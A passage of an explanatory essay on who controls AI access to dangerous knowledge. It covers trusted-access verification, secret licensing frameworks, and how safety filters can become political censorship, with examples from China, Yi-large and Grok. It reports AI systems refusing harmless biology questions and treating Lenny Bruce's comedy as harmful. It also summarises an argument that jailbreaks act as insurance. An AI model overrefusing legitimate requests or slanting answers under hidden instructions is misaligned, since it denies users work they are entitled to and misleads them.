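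Verification establishes who someone is and where they work, but not what they will do with the answer. The bird flu researcher whom Anthropic banned worked at a credible institution, and a scientist in a secret weapons programme might have excellent credentials. People can also borrow or buy an identity, as the operator of the unauthorised service did. Anthropic therefore wants to combine verification with stored records to notice misuse after it has let someone in.

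Wybitul warns that linking real names to questions, as those records do, makes surveillance and leaks more likely. A scientist's questions may reveal an unpublished idea or a patient's illness, and a government that helps run the programme might want that information.

Access will also be unequal. Anthropic's research plan for laboratories is open only to scientists who lead research groups at universities and non-profit institutions, who can then add members of their labs. That rule covers only who can buy a plan, but a similar rule for trusted access to dangerous information would exclude independent researchers and small companies. Some countries also don't issue the certificates that a company might demand. Wybitul suggests that companies approve people there by hand, which would help a few researchers but would be slow for many. The plan for sharing the H5N1 papers ran into the same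 problem.

### Rules that nobody can read

Trusted access lets a company, alone or with a government, decide which scientists can use the best tools. A private company has reasons both to answer and to refuse, which may be why refusal scores differ by more than 90 percentage points between models. A government agency has no sales to lose, so the argument about credit and blame applies to it more strongly. But it can set one rule for every company, and voters and courts have some power over it.

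In autumn 2026 the US government became more involved in these decisions. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a new framework for frontier models as a licensing system in all but name. As of 13 October the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

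A government may have good reasons to keep the technical details of its tests secret, but those reasons don't justify hiding which models need approval. If the framework is secret, a small developer can't tell whether it applies to its models, and a scientist who loses access to a model can't tell whether the government or the company made the decision.

Anthropic has proposed a more open system, in which large developers would test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research. Outsiders could examine some of the reasons behind decisions, and the scope would stay fairly narrow. Anthropic would have to follow these rules, but so would its competitors, and a large company can afford the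 testing more easily than a small one.

### A filter can block other subjects

A company that can stop its model from discussing virus engineering can use the same methods to stop it from discussing a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on making models safe is therefore dual-use too. Changing the training data takes a lot of money and skill but alters what the model knows. A company can add a filter or an instruction to a finished model cheaply and quickly, and remove it just as quickly.

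In China, companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data. The country's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists saw the model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had checked the finished text.

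Private owners can do this as well. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and the model's tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Companies without a political aim can also restrict legitimate expression. Time's *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated* complained that leading AI systems treated the routines of Lenny Bruce, an American comedian prosecuted for obscenity in the 1960s, as harmful.

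Better safety methods help a censor who doesn't want to ban AI altogether, because a precise filter can remove one subject and leave the rest of the product useful. Critics could reply that censors don't need safety research, since a government can ban foreign models, and that courts and constitutions limit what a democratic government can order. Ball and Hackemann accept part of this but note that the legal protection depends on a strong rule of law, and that in the United States the First Amendment might protect a company that slants its own model.

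Evans and colleagues use a test from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon to tell the two uses apart. People who want to govern themselves can reasonably accept a ban on bomb-making instructions, since almost everyone recognises the danger and the ban doesn't stop anyone from forming an opinion. They could not reasonably accept a ban on arguments for revolution, even if it prevented as much violence, because the government would be deciding which ideas they could hear. By this test, a rule against explaining how to make a virus more transmissible is acceptable in principle, but a rule against criticising a government's response to an epidemic is not. The test is harder to apply to some questions, such as whether a government laboratory caused an outbreak, which may involve both politics and dangerous methods.

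### Somebody has to set the limits

Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian argument against any limits. Microsoft doesn't check what people type in Word, so an AI company shouldn't decide what adults may ask. On this view, jailbreaks are a kind of insurance, much as private networks help people get around internet censorship. The comparison with Word works for opinions, which a user can write with or without a model, but it fails when a user doesn't know how to make a weapon and the model can supply the missing steps, something Word can't do.

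A company whose model answers everything has also made a choice, and people who never use the model could be harmed by it. Ball and Hackemann want safety research to continue for much the same reason. They want independent auditors to see how companies train and restrict their models, more competition so that users can choose between models with different rules, and better public tests for suppressed information. Competition also gives someone whom one model has refused more models to try, a drawback they do not discuss.

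Public tests look like the most practical of these remedies, because outsiders can run them without a company's permission. SecureBio noticed within days that Opus 5.5 had started refusing fewer harmless biology questions. Asking the same models a similar set of questions about elections, protests and recent history every week would reveal whether a filter meant for pathogens had started blocking political topics. Ball and Hackemann found that existing tests of this kind are mostly narrow, and many cover only censorship in China.
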